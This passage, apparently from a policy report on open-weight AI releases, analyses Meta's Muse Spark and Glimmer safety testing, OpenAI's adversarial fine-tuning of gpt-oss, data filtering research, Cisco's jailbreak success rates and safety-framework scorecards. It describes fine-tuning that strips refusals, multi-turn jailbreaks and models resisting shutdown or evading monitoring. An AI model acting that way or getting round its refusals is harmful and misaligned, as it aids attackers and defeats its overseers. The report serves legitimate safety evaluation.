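| Virology troubleshooting | 26.1 | 37.0 | 49.7 | 48.0 |
| Molecular biology troubleshooting | 41.2 | 41.5 | 54.4 | 58.9 |
| Practical knowledge of human pathogens | 44.9 | 52.3 | 55.7 | 59.6 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 64.7 | 80.2 | 87.3 | 81.9 |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge | 77.1 | 75.2 | 85.6 | 84.2 |

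Glimmer did better than Llama 4 Maverick on all four biology tests in the table, though the margin in molecular biology was negligible. Glimmer is small enough to run on one person's computer, so a low rating for it does not mean that Meta's open models have stopped improving in this area. Meta's argument rests on marginal risk. Google's similarly sized open-weight Gemma 4 31B beat Glimmer on four of the card's six tests, and Kimi K3 beat it on all six, so an attacker looking for an open model to help with biology would have had better choices.

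The card describes refusal training, including examples of safe behaviour when the model uses tools, and advises companies to add their own guardrails. It does not mention adversarial fine-tuning, which would test what the model could do after hostile training. Meta also refers to a separate evaluation report, so it may have run such a test. But developers deciding whether to use Glimmer would look at the card, so the results would belong there, beside the ratings.

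On the day of the release, Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) offered tools for fine-tuning the model and reported that a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory was enough for the lighter methods.

### When a stronger model's rating covers a weaker one

Meta's inference for Glimmer is simple. Suppose that c(M) is the most dangerous help an attacker could get from model M in one domain, and T is the level at which Meta would rate a model "high". The reasoning is then:

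c(Glimmer) ≤ c(Muse Spark) < T

If Glimmer is less capable than Muse Spark, and Muse Spark is below the threshold even without safeguards, then Glimmer must be below it too, and testing it again would add little. This reasoning holds for cyber, where Meta based Muse Spark's rating on capabilities alone. It fails for chemistry and biology, the domain where Meta did test Glimmer, because Muse Spark had crossed the threshold before safeguards and Glimmer could have crossed it too.

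The first part, c(Glimmer) ≤ c(Muse Spark), is harder to defend, because a model that is weaker on average can still be stronger at some skills. Muse Spark failed the network scenarios because it could not string many steps together, and Meta designed Glimmer to carry out long sequences of steps, use tools and recover from errors. Glimmer is probably still worse at hacking overall, and Muse Spark's score of zero out of ten suggests that it was well below the threshold. Meta could have checked this with modest effort by running a few dozen of the same cyber tests on Glimmer.

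Open weights create a further problem because anyone can fine-tune Glimmer, whereas Meta measured Muse Spark without adversarial fine-tuning. A small model trained intensively on hacking may overtake a larger one without that training, so the relevant test is whether Glimmer reaches the threshold after hostile training. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tried to answer this question for gpt-oss by training the models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

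The inference is weakest for loss of control. That risk depends partly on a model's abilities, such as evading monitoring, which should be lower in a weaker model. But it also depends on tendencies, such as a willingness to deceive or resist shutdown, which need not decline with ability. Muse Spark did worse than more capable models on the artificial shutdown scenarios. Glimmer might have inherited that tendency from Muse Spark or lost it in training, and only testing could show which.

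### The larger weights arrive

The extent of Meta's return to open weights was unclear for some weeks. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in early September, it would not say whether it planned to publish the model's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Meta did keep its promise about the earlier version, publishing Muse Spark Open on 15 October. The model has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at each step. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing SiliconANGLE, reports that it is based on Muse Spark 1.2. Meta calls it the most capable open-weight model from an American company. Muse Wonder, Meta's strongest model line, remains closed, and Wang gave security and performance as the reasons for holding back the most advanced models, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open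 weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people can modify the model and run it outside the company's control. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) also reports Meta's statement that the model passed release criteria derived from the company's scaling framework. Arab 48 gives some of Meta's coding and tool-use scores, but neither article includes safety test results or mentions adversarial fine-tuning. News articles often omit such details, so their absence tells us little about Meta's testing. Still, Meta's assurance that the model passed is much weaker evidence than the tables it published in April.

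The gap matters because of how Meta rated the original Muse Spark. Version 1.2 is a later model in the same line, so it probably has similar or greater knowledge of chemistry and biology, unless Meta removed some of it. The April safeguards that depended on Meta's servers do not protect a downloaded copy. Meta could have justified the release in several ways, some much stronger than others.

Extra refusal training would deter only casual misuse. Removing hazardous knowledge from the model would protect against misuse for longer, though Meta would need to show by adversarial fine-tuning that the knowledge could not easily be restored. Meta could also have argued that a release would add little marginal risk. By August, Kimi K3 matched or beat the original Muse Spark on several biology tests, so publishing a comparable model might not have given attackers much they didn't already have.

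The marginal-risk argument is hard to reconcile with the April decision. Meta rated Muse Spark "high" even though OSS Model A, which anyone could already download, had done almost as well on the bottleneck tasks. Meta should explain why the availability of a similarly dangerous open model would lower the rating in October when it did not in April or, if something else reduced the risk, publish the test that shows this.

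In the April report, Meta promised additional reports if it released the model in a substantially different setting or in versions with a different risk profile. It did so for other variants. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* examines what changed when the model gained new abilities to act, and its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covers a mode in which several copies work together. Publishing the weights changes the setting far more than either of these variants did.

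### Why Meta reported more

Meta published little about Llama 4 in April 2025 and a great deal about Muse Spark a year later. In between, it stopped releasing the weights of its flagship model, reorganised its AI work, built a much stronger system and came under new legal duties. All of these changes could have contributed to the fuller disclosure, but one company's history is not enough to fully separate their effects.

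Because the release was closed, Meta could find a high risk, place filters and monitoring around the model, and still launch on schedule. A developer that publishes weights has fewer ways to lower a high rating, so a candid test is more likely to stop the release. That gives the developer a reason to test or report less. But open release does not prevent detailed reporting, as Meta showed with the two uplift studies for Llama 3.

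Muse Spark's greater capability is a good explanation for how much testing Meta did. According to The Decoder, Muse Spark scored 52 on a general index from Artificial Analysis, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick. Meta could not have released a model near the top of the field with only the short statements it had used for Llama 4. Capability is a weaker explanation for why Meta published the results, including unflattering ones such as Apollo's.

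The new leadership probably mattered there. The preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team in Wang's division wrote the Muse Spark report. But Meta had published its first framework before the reorganisation, so the new team extended an existing process. Meta's caution about open weights began around the time of the reorganisation. In a July 2025 policy paper, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source", as The Decoder's *Meta sees early signs of self-improving AI* reported.

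Meta would also have legal reasons to publish a formal document. Muse Spark came out after the EU's rules took effect and about four months before the Commission could enforce them. Because Meta had not signed the Code of Practice, it needed another way to show compliance, and a long report on testing is an obvious one. Meta had already published the training data summary that the EU requires, which AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026) evaluated in July. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. The EU and California laws also cover highly capable open-weight models.

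Meta released both open models under the same leadership and framework as the closed model, and with most of the same legal duties. If those were enough to produce full reporting, Muse Spark Open should have come with a report comparable to April's. It is a good test of this, unlike Glimmer, which is a weaker model and so needs less evidence. So far, much less evidence has been publicly reported for Muse Spark Open, which suggests that Meta found it easier to stay open about risk when it controlled access to the model. A detailed report on the open version that included adversarial fine-tuning would be strong evidence against that reading.

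## OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how capable a well-resourced attacker could make the model in biology and cybersecurity through further training. It published the results in August 2025. OpenAI concluded that the modified model stayed below its "High" capability threshold and offered only slightly more help with biology than open models that attackers could already download. Public accounts of Muse Spark Open do not mention a similar test.

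### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Developers of earlier open models mostly estimated harm by measuring how often the released version refused harmful requests. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* points out that refusal rates are of little use for estimating the harm an attacker could do after changing the model. It assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, access to specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

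*Badllama 3* showed that removing a model's refusals costs very little. OpenAI's larger budget let it test whether adversarial fine-tuning could also teach gpt-oss dangerous skills that it lacked.

OpenAI first trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, to comply with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without harming general ability. It then trained this version further in either biology or hacking, with the same system it uses to train its own reasoning models. Both versions could search the web, and the hacking version could also run security tools. OpenAI kept the modified weights private and says it shared only high-level details of the training.

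OpenAI left out AI self-improvement, the third risk category in its safety framework, because it judged gpt-oss to be far below the threshold and thought a little extra training was unlikely to close the gap.

For comparison, OpenAI used o3, a closed model that it had already rated below "High" in both domains. In July 2025 it had begun treating another closed model, ChatGPT agent, as "High" for biology and chemistry, so o3 was not far below the threshold.

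### Results in biology

The open models in the comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers. OpenAI used four main tests:

- multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that laboratory workers rarely write down
- 108 questions about repairing errors that the testers had put into published laboratory procedures
- long-form questions on the stages of creating a biological threat
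- questions about errors in 52 unpublished procedures that scientists had used themselves, so that no model could have memorised them

| Test | Expert score for comparison | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practical knowledge | 80% | Lower | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | Lower | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
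| Long-form threat questions | About 20% | Higher | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |

The 80 per cent expert score in the first row is the score for choosing the experts' most common answer to each question, not an average. A PhD scientist at the 80th percentile scored 63 per cent on that test, and every model scored higher, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

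SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search. Overall, the model scored below o3 in OpenAI's own tests, but the gap was small and hardly appears in SecureBio's results.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web search. The released version scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer, while the compliant version could already do much of what the test required. OpenAI also had several copies of the model vote on each answer, but this did not raise the score.

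### Results in cybersecurity

OpenAI's main cyber test was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find hidden text. OpenAI trained the model on 264 challenges and kept professional-level ones for the final test. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in twelve tries. The fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was small enough to be due to chance.

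The second cyber test used five simulated networks, where a model had to find weaknesses and combine them into a complete attack. No model solved any of these without help.

Adversarial fine-tuning improved gpt-oss less in cybersecurity than in biology. The original model had never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training, the model did not try to search the web in 74 per cent of cases, and searching helped it make progress only 4 per cent of the time. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and giving up on promising approaches. Extra training on hacking puzzles did little to fix these.

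An attacker can also simply try again. OpenAI estimated how the success rate would grow with the number of attempts, *k*:

success rate = 100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α))

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for attempts that fail for the same reason. Attempts are independent when α is 1, and each extra attempt adds less when α is lower. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75 per cent on the professional challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching downloaded code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attacks on a live network would probably attract attention.

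### How much "below o3" establishes

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews evidence under the company's framework, agreed that the fine-tuned model had not reached "High" in either domain. Reviewers at METR pointed out that o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests. It fell short only on the test about errors in published procedures, so the judgement about the whole domain seemed to depend heavily on that one result. OpenAI later added the test on unpublished procedures, where o3 and the fine-tuned gpt-oss also scored below experts.

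Being below o3 is also limited reassurance, because a model nearly as good as o3 still has a lot of relevant knowledge. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22.1 per cent for expert virologists, and outperformed 94 per cent of the experts on questions in their own specialities. Doing well on the test does not mean that a model can guide a novice through a whole weapons project.

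OpenAI's "High" category covers both chemistry and biology, but all the tests it lists for the category are about biology. The tests therefore support its conclusion about biological weapons better than its conclusion about chemical weapons.

OpenAI also did not run the adversarial fine-tuning on gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model. For biology, it is reasonable to assume that the smaller model is less dangerous, because its factual knowledge is much weaker. It scored 6.7 per cent on a general factual test, against 16.8 per cent for the larger model. But on one mathematics competition with tools, the smaller model scored 98.7 per cent and the larger one 97.9. OpenAI would have had to test the smaller model to be sure that it was also less dangerous in skills that depend more on reasoning than on knowledge.

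### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI gave the comparison with other open models more weight than in its earlier releases because it could do little to control gpt-oss afterwards. Its argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm that matters in a release decision is the harm that the release adds.
2. Attackers can already use the open models that other developers have published.
3. On most biology tests, at least one of those models did about as well as gpt-oss.
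4. Test scores are a reasonable guide to how much a model would help an attacker.
5. Publishing gpt-oss therefore adds little biological risk.

The comparison with existing models is sound as far as it goes, since OpenAI could not have removed Kimi K2 from anyone's computer by withholding gpt-oss. It does not follow that the added risk is zero. An attacker can use a different model for each part of a project, so the risk that a new model adds on task *i* depends on the best existing model for that task:

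Δᵢ = max(0, c(new model, *i*) − best existing c(*i*))

Here c is how much a model helps with the task. On most of OpenAI's biology tests Δ was close to zero, but gpt-oss clearly beat all three rivals on the questions about unpublished procedures, even before adversarial fine-tuning. Those questions come closest to the problems of real laboratory work. Every model still did worse than a good human expert, so the added help was probably modest. OpenAI accordingly says that gpt-oss may add a small amount of biological capability.

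The comparison was also uneven because OpenAI gave gpt-oss adversarial fine-tuning and web search but did not train rival models the same way. It therefore underestimated what attackers could get from the rivals. This error is on the cautious side because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. When OpenAI compared the rivals with the released gpt-oss without web search, the condition closest to theirs, another open model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most tests.

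The inference from scores to harm is weaker. Most of the tests use harmless questions that resemble the difficult parts of building a weapon, and the researchers acknowledge that ease of use or a tendency to invent facts could also affect how much a model helps. The original 2025 summary of *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* says that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. The version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, nonetheless makes the stronger claim that the "net new harm" from releasing it is limited. OpenAI measured differences in scores, so any conclusion about harm depends on assumptions that it has not tested with people.

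#### A baseline that rises with each release

OpenAI started with DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main comparison, but Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through its work. By then, SecureBio had finished its assessment, in which the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek. OpenAI later tested the two newer models and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Releasing gpt-oss would therefore have seemed to add more risk a few weeks earlier.

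Any rule based only on added risk can miss increases that accumulate over several releases. Suppose eight releases each improve the best open score by four points, about the gap SecureBio measured between gpt-oss and DeepSeek. Each developer could say its release made little difference, but together they would have raised the score by 32 points. The least careful developer can also raise the baseline for everyone else, because the baseline depends on which models are available, whether or not anyone tested them.

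OpenAI's researchers warn developers to consider absolute risk as well as the risk a model adds to existing open models, so that a series of small steps does not take open models to "High" or beyond. Their study considered both, since its comparison with o3 tested absolute capability. But they did not say what OpenAI would do with a model that had crossed the "High" threshold when an equally dangerous open model already existed. In that case the two tests would support different decisions, and OpenAI would have to choose which mattered more.

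In Meta's 2026 tests, the open model Kimi K3 scored about four points higher on the Virology Capabilities Test than the score reported for o3, the closed model OpenAI had used for comparison. The difference is approximate because the testers may have used different questions or settings, but at least one open model now seems to match o3.

This is reassuring for gpt-oss, because an attacker would now have better open models to choose from. It also means that a developer could publish a much more capable model than gpt-oss and still claim that it added little.

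Closed models have advanced further. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. On the test of rare specialist knowledge, which SecureBio had also used for gpt-oss, the model scored 68 per cent, about nine points more than its predecessor. A comparison with o3 therefore no longer shows how close an open model is to the best available, though open models will not necessarily reach GPT-5.6 Sol's level on any particular schedule.

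SecureBio also tests how readily models answer risky biology questions. In its *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a few highly capable closed models had the strongest protections. SecureBio concluded that those protections offer little practical security if people can freely get capable open models that answer the same questions. An open release can therefore reduce the value of safeguards on other companies' models, an effect that is easy to overlook in the marginal-risk argument.

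#### Better training and better tools

OpenAI's result describes what its researchers could do with gpt-oss in mid-2025, but the weights will stay available while training methods improve. The researchers list several reasons they may have underestimated the model: their training data was small and incomplete, the software they used to run the model was simple, and they did not restore the hazardous text that OpenAI had removed before pre-training. A team that divided an attack among several cooperating copies of the model, or gave it specialised software, might get more from it.

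Tools seem particularly important in biology, where web search had already produced part of the gain. In cybersecurity, simple changes to how the model worked and other forms of training added at most four percentage points, so the model seems less likely to have much hidden hacking ability. A new generation of models was the greater danger. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's score on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27 per cent with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. OpenAI's finding that hostile training adds little to hacking ability might not hold for an open model with stronger general skills than gpt-oss.

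Improved training of gpt-oss matters less once a better open model exists, since an attacker would normally start with the better model. The finding on gpt-oss therefore becomes less important over time, even as it becomes less certain. Developers need to repeat the test for each substantially stronger model.

#### Harms outside the two domains

OpenAI chose biology and cybersecurity because it thought adversarial fine-tuning might raise gpt-oss to "High" capability in those two categories. It did not fine-tune the model to test how well it could run scams, produce propaganda or assist child sexual exploitation. For child sexual exploitation, the harm depends mostly on whether the model complies. The released model avoided unsafe answers in 96.7 per cent of OpenAI's harder test conversations on sexual content involving minors, but anyone can undo the training responsible for that.

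Attackers may well have had other open models for these purposes too, which would help defend the release, but OpenAI's comparison does not show this because it covered only biology. The company's researchers acknowledge that gpt-oss may have effects in areas they did not measure.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to examine its method before release. METR, which did not test gpt-oss, published an account of its review in October 2025. OpenAI gave METR an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, a closed model that OpenAI had given the same kind of adversarial fine-tuning. The reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions.

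OpenAI limited reviewers to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and would either draw out more of the model's dangerous capabilities or improve the tests. OpenAI also had to be able to carry out each recommendation within 14 working days, using data it could obtain. The time limit suited a company about to release a model, but it ruled out slower work such as a trial with human participants.

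METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. The urgent ones included training the model on problems closer to the laboratory test that o3 had failed, checking that test for errors, and reporting which failures were refusals and which showed a lack of ability. OpenAI acted on these. An earlier version of the laboratory test had overestimated models' abilities, so OpenAI corrected it and reran every model.

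| Type of recommendation | METR made | METR counts as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out capabilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

These add up to eight, although METR says that OpenAI counted nine. The ninth may be an urgent recommendation that OpenAI publish clear criteria for rating a model "High", which METR considered only partly adopted. OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it set them.

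The most important gap left by the review is the lack of a published figure for the "High" threshold. Outsiders can see that the fine-tuned model scored below o3 on most tests, but they cannot calculate how far either model was from "High". If OpenAI later raised the threshold, they would have no earlier figure to compare it with. The absolute test therefore gives outsiders only limited assurance against the slow rise in capability that OpenAI's researchers warned about.

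OpenAI reports that its outside reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it adopted 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers considered urgent. It explained why it rejected the rest. For example, it declined to drop the test on published procedures, which one recommendation had called an imperfect measure of real troubleshooting, because the test gave information that the other tests did not.

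METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve its account. METR says this did not change its conclusions, though OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between the draft and published versions of the study. METR judged only whether OpenAI's method could reveal what a malicious actor might do with the model. It did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should have released the weights. OpenAI can fairly credit METR with improvements to its method, but cannot cite the review as an endorsement of the release.

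METR also noted a risk outside the assumed attack. A biology company might spend heavily to retrain gpt-oss for legitimate research and then publish the improved model. A malicious user could start from that model without needing a million dollars of their own.

### Removing hazardous knowledge before training

OpenAI filtered the pre-training data to limit what attackers could recover. It reused the CBRN filters it had developed for GPT-4o and cut the amount of text from several biology-related datasets by about half.

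Reducing the biology text in gpt-oss's training data had no noticeable effect. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. After OpenAI removed the refusals from both, the two models did about equally well on biology tests. OpenAI concluded that the reduction had brought no easy gains in safety, but that an attacker might also gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

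This comparison measures the effect of halving the biology data, but not necessarily that of the older CBRN filters. OpenAI has not published how much material those filters removed or how well gpt-oss would have done without them. This is not unusual. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed developers that had mentioned filtering and found that none gave precise details of what it had removed, how, or how much.

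#### The "Deep Ignorance" experiments

O'Brien and colleagues work at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They tested filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models had the same design, and each was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. Some learned from ordinary data and others from data without material related to biological threats.

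The filter first used a list of suspicious terms to pick out any document that contained at least two of them. A small classifier then judged whether each of those documents was hazardous or ordinary biology. The strongest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had picked out, about 8 per cent of the pre-training documents and 9 per cent of those used in a shorter final stage. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train a model, so the extra computing is a poor reason for a large developer not to try it.

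The team gave the models a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46 per cent, and the unfiltered model had been trained only until it reached 50. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and tested each answer separately so that the models could not compare the options. On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and reasoning.

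The researchers then attacked the models by training them further on up to 305 million tokens of scientific text on hazardous topics, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times longer than models with the best existing defences added after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which a company might do without any harmful purpose, quickly undid those added defences but did not give the filtered models the hazardous knowledge they lacked.

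Filtering did not stop the models from using a relevant passage that the researchers put in the prompt. Circuit breaking, an added defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, reduced this ability. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put such a passage in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model gives little extra help in such a case, because someone who can find the right passage could read it without the model. This is convincing for a simple factual question, but less so for a novice who has a scientific paper and cannot understand it or work out why an experiment failed. OpenAI's laboratory tests are meant to measure help with such problems.

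The team also tried adding false biology to the training data. This did not improve on filtering and often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because the invented documents still made them more familiar with the subject.

The two studies are compatible. A model can still learn a fact that appears in many documents after a developer removes half of them, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything on the topic. Their models were also much smaller than gpt-oss, could not search the web and were tested on factual knowledge, so a large reasoning model might reconstruct more of the missing information.

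The attacks were also far cheaper. Each took about 17 hours on two processors, or roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 an hour per processor. The million-dollar attacker in OpenAI's study could afford about ten thousand times as much computing. Filtering is the most promising protection for open weights against an attacker with a modest budget, but no one has shown that it would withstand the attacker in OpenAI's study. To test that, a developer would have to filter a large model's training data thoroughly, put the model through OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning and publish the results of both.

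### gpt-oss-safeguard

Shortly after gpt-oss, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of guard models in the same two sizes. Like Mistral's Shieldstral, they classify content according to a policy. OpenAI recommends them for filtering prompts and answers or labelling online content, and the original gpt-oss models for chat.

Cisco, which sells security software for AI systems, tested all four models in 2026 as if they were chatbots. It sent them disguised and encoded requests, first in single prompts and then in conversations where the attacker could adjust to each answer.

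| Model | Attack success rate, single prompt | Attack success rate, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.24% | 61.22% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 12.33% | 78.57% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.17% | 79.59% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 17.55% | 91.84% |

Cisco's single-prompt result for gpt-oss-120b is broadly consistent with OpenAI's jailbreak tests, in which the model avoided unsafe answers 98 to 99 per cent of the time and did about as well as o4-mini. Cisco used different attacks, so a somewhat higher failure rate is unsurprising. The multi-turn attacks are more worrying because they require persistence but no access to the weights. OpenAI also found that gpt-oss-120b was worse than o4-mini at following a company's instructions when a user tried to override them. It succeeded 78.0 per cent of the time, against 91.7 per cent for o4-mini. A company that uses gpt-oss in a public service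 therefore cannot rely on instructions to the model alone.

Cisco describes the guard models' improvements as inconsistent, but the guard models did worse overall than the standard models in all four comparisons. The gaps in the conversation tests may be less precise than they appear, since all four percentages would fit a sample of 98 conversations per model. The difference between the two larger models would then be 17 conversations.

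These results are little help in judging gpt-oss-safeguard as a filter. Cisco measured how the models behaved as chatbots. Anyone can use them that way, though OpenAI advises against it. A company choosing a filter would need to know how often gpt-oss-safeguard misses harmful content, and how often it blocks harmless content, when it applies that company's policy.

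## Other Western open-weight developers compared

Many other Western organisations publish model weights. Google earns its money mainly from advertising and cloud services, NVIDIA from chips, Microsoft from software and cloud services, and IBM from software and consulting. Three American developers, the Seattle non-profit Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) and the start-ups Arcee AI and Reflection AI, make open models their main product. In Europe, Swiss public institutions built the language model Apertus, and the German company Black Forest Labs makes image generators. Cohere, in Canada, sells language models to businesses.

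### Who has published a framework

Of the six practices, published safety frameworks are the easiest to compare across developers, because METR keeps a list of them. The table shows each developer's status in the December 2025 copy of that list.

| Developer and models | Home | Main source of money | Status on METR's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemma) | United States | Advertising, cloud services | Published |
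| NVIDIA (Nemotron) | United States | Chips | Published |
| Microsoft (Phi) | United States | Software, cloud services | Published |
| IBM (Granite) | United States | Software, consulting | Signed in Seoul, summary of existing practice only |
| Cohere (Command) | Canada | Models and software for businesses | Published |
| Ai2 (OLMo) | United States | Donations and grants | Not listed |
| Arcee AI, Reflection AI | United States | Investors, services around open models | Not listed |
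| Apertus | Switzerland | Public funds | Not listed |
| Black Forest Labs (FLUX) | Germany | Access to and licences for image models | Not listed |

Twenty organisations had signed the Seoul commitments by then. Twelve had published a framework and six, including Mistral, had not. The other two were IBM, which had summarised how it already governed AI but had no framework for severe risks, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI running on its devices. An older copy of METR's list includes NVIDIA among the companies that had published nothing, so NVIDIA was late to publish.

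None of the developers in the last four rows signed the commitments made at the Seoul summit, so unlike Mistral, none has broken them. Some could hardly have been asked to sign, since Apertus came out more than a year after the summit and Reflection AI was a new company in 2024. Few small developers build models advanced enough for the commitments to cover.

A developer can train its models to refuse harmful requests, test them and publish the results without writing a safety framework. Ai2 also publishes its training data, so outsiders can check what hazardous material a model learned from. Mistral has refused to allow that. Publishing the data does not make a model refuse harmful requests, though, and Ai2's OLMo 7B received a low grade from MLCommons. That grade is weak evidence about Ai2's later work.

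The whole list of practices fits Black Forest Labs poorly because the company makes image generators, which cannot give instructions for culturing a pathogen. The more obvious dangers of its models are fake pictures of real people and sexual images of children. Developers of closed image models can add a watermark or digital label to every picture on their servers. Tse and colleagues point out that a person running downloaded weights can skip that step, and can remove a label built into the model by training the model further. For a company like Black Forest Labs, filtering the training images would do more good than setting a threshold for biological weapons.

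### How much the twelve frameworks promise

Having a framework can mean very different things. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, compared all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Its researchers took the principles of risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into 65 criteria, grouped under four headings with equal weight:

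- risk identification, meaning which dangers the company looks for and how it thinks they could lead to harm
- risk analysis and evaluation, meaning how much risk it will accept and what measurements would show that a model has gone too far
- risk treatment, meaning the safeguards it will apply and how it will check that they work
- risk governance, meaning who decides, who checks the decision and what the public learns

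The researchers scored each company on each criterion from 0, for something its framework never mentions, to 100. They gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". One researcher first scored the criteria under the first three headings, another scored governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores, so a company can dispute a particular one.

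| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
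| Best existing practices combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

Anthropic came first with 34 per cent. The last row is the average, with the same weights, of the highest score any company reached on each criterion. Companies could gain the most by copying one another on governance. For example, Anthropic scored 75 per cent for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored zero.

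Meta scored 41 per cent for risk modelling, where it had published concrete threat scenarios, the highest of the twelve. It was weakest on governance, which fits a framework that leaves the final decision to senior managers without an outside check. NVIDIA, by contrast, scored slightly above the median for governance but only 11 per cent for analysis and evaluation, which covers thresholds.

Cohere came last. It had excluded radiological and nuclear weapons and the risk of models acting or copying themselves autonomously, on the grounds that studies of these dangers are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". That is partly fair, since the evidence on autonomous replication in particular is thin. But poor evidence about a danger is usually a reason to measure it, and Cohere could have promised to revisit the question as methods improved. A better defence would be that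 its models are too far behind the leaders to matter, but Cohere would need test results to support that.

Leaving out the treatment heading and averaging the other three barely changes the comparison. That heading may be unfair to companies that publish weights, because it rewards information security and monitoring of use, which do little for a model that anyone can download. Without it, OpenAI would score 32 per cent, Meta 22, NVIDIA 16 and Cohere 6. The gap between Meta and OpenAI comes mainly from governance, where publishing weights is no obstacle.

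The scores measure written commitments. SaferAI acknowledges that a company may do more or less in private than it writes down, citing xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. SaferAI's criteria also credit a company for having thresholds without assessing whether they are low enough. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent.

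Rankings also depend on the criteria. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent because it also counted factors such as published safety research and model cards. Several of the frameworks are out of date. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, Meta did the same in April, and Google published a new version that month.

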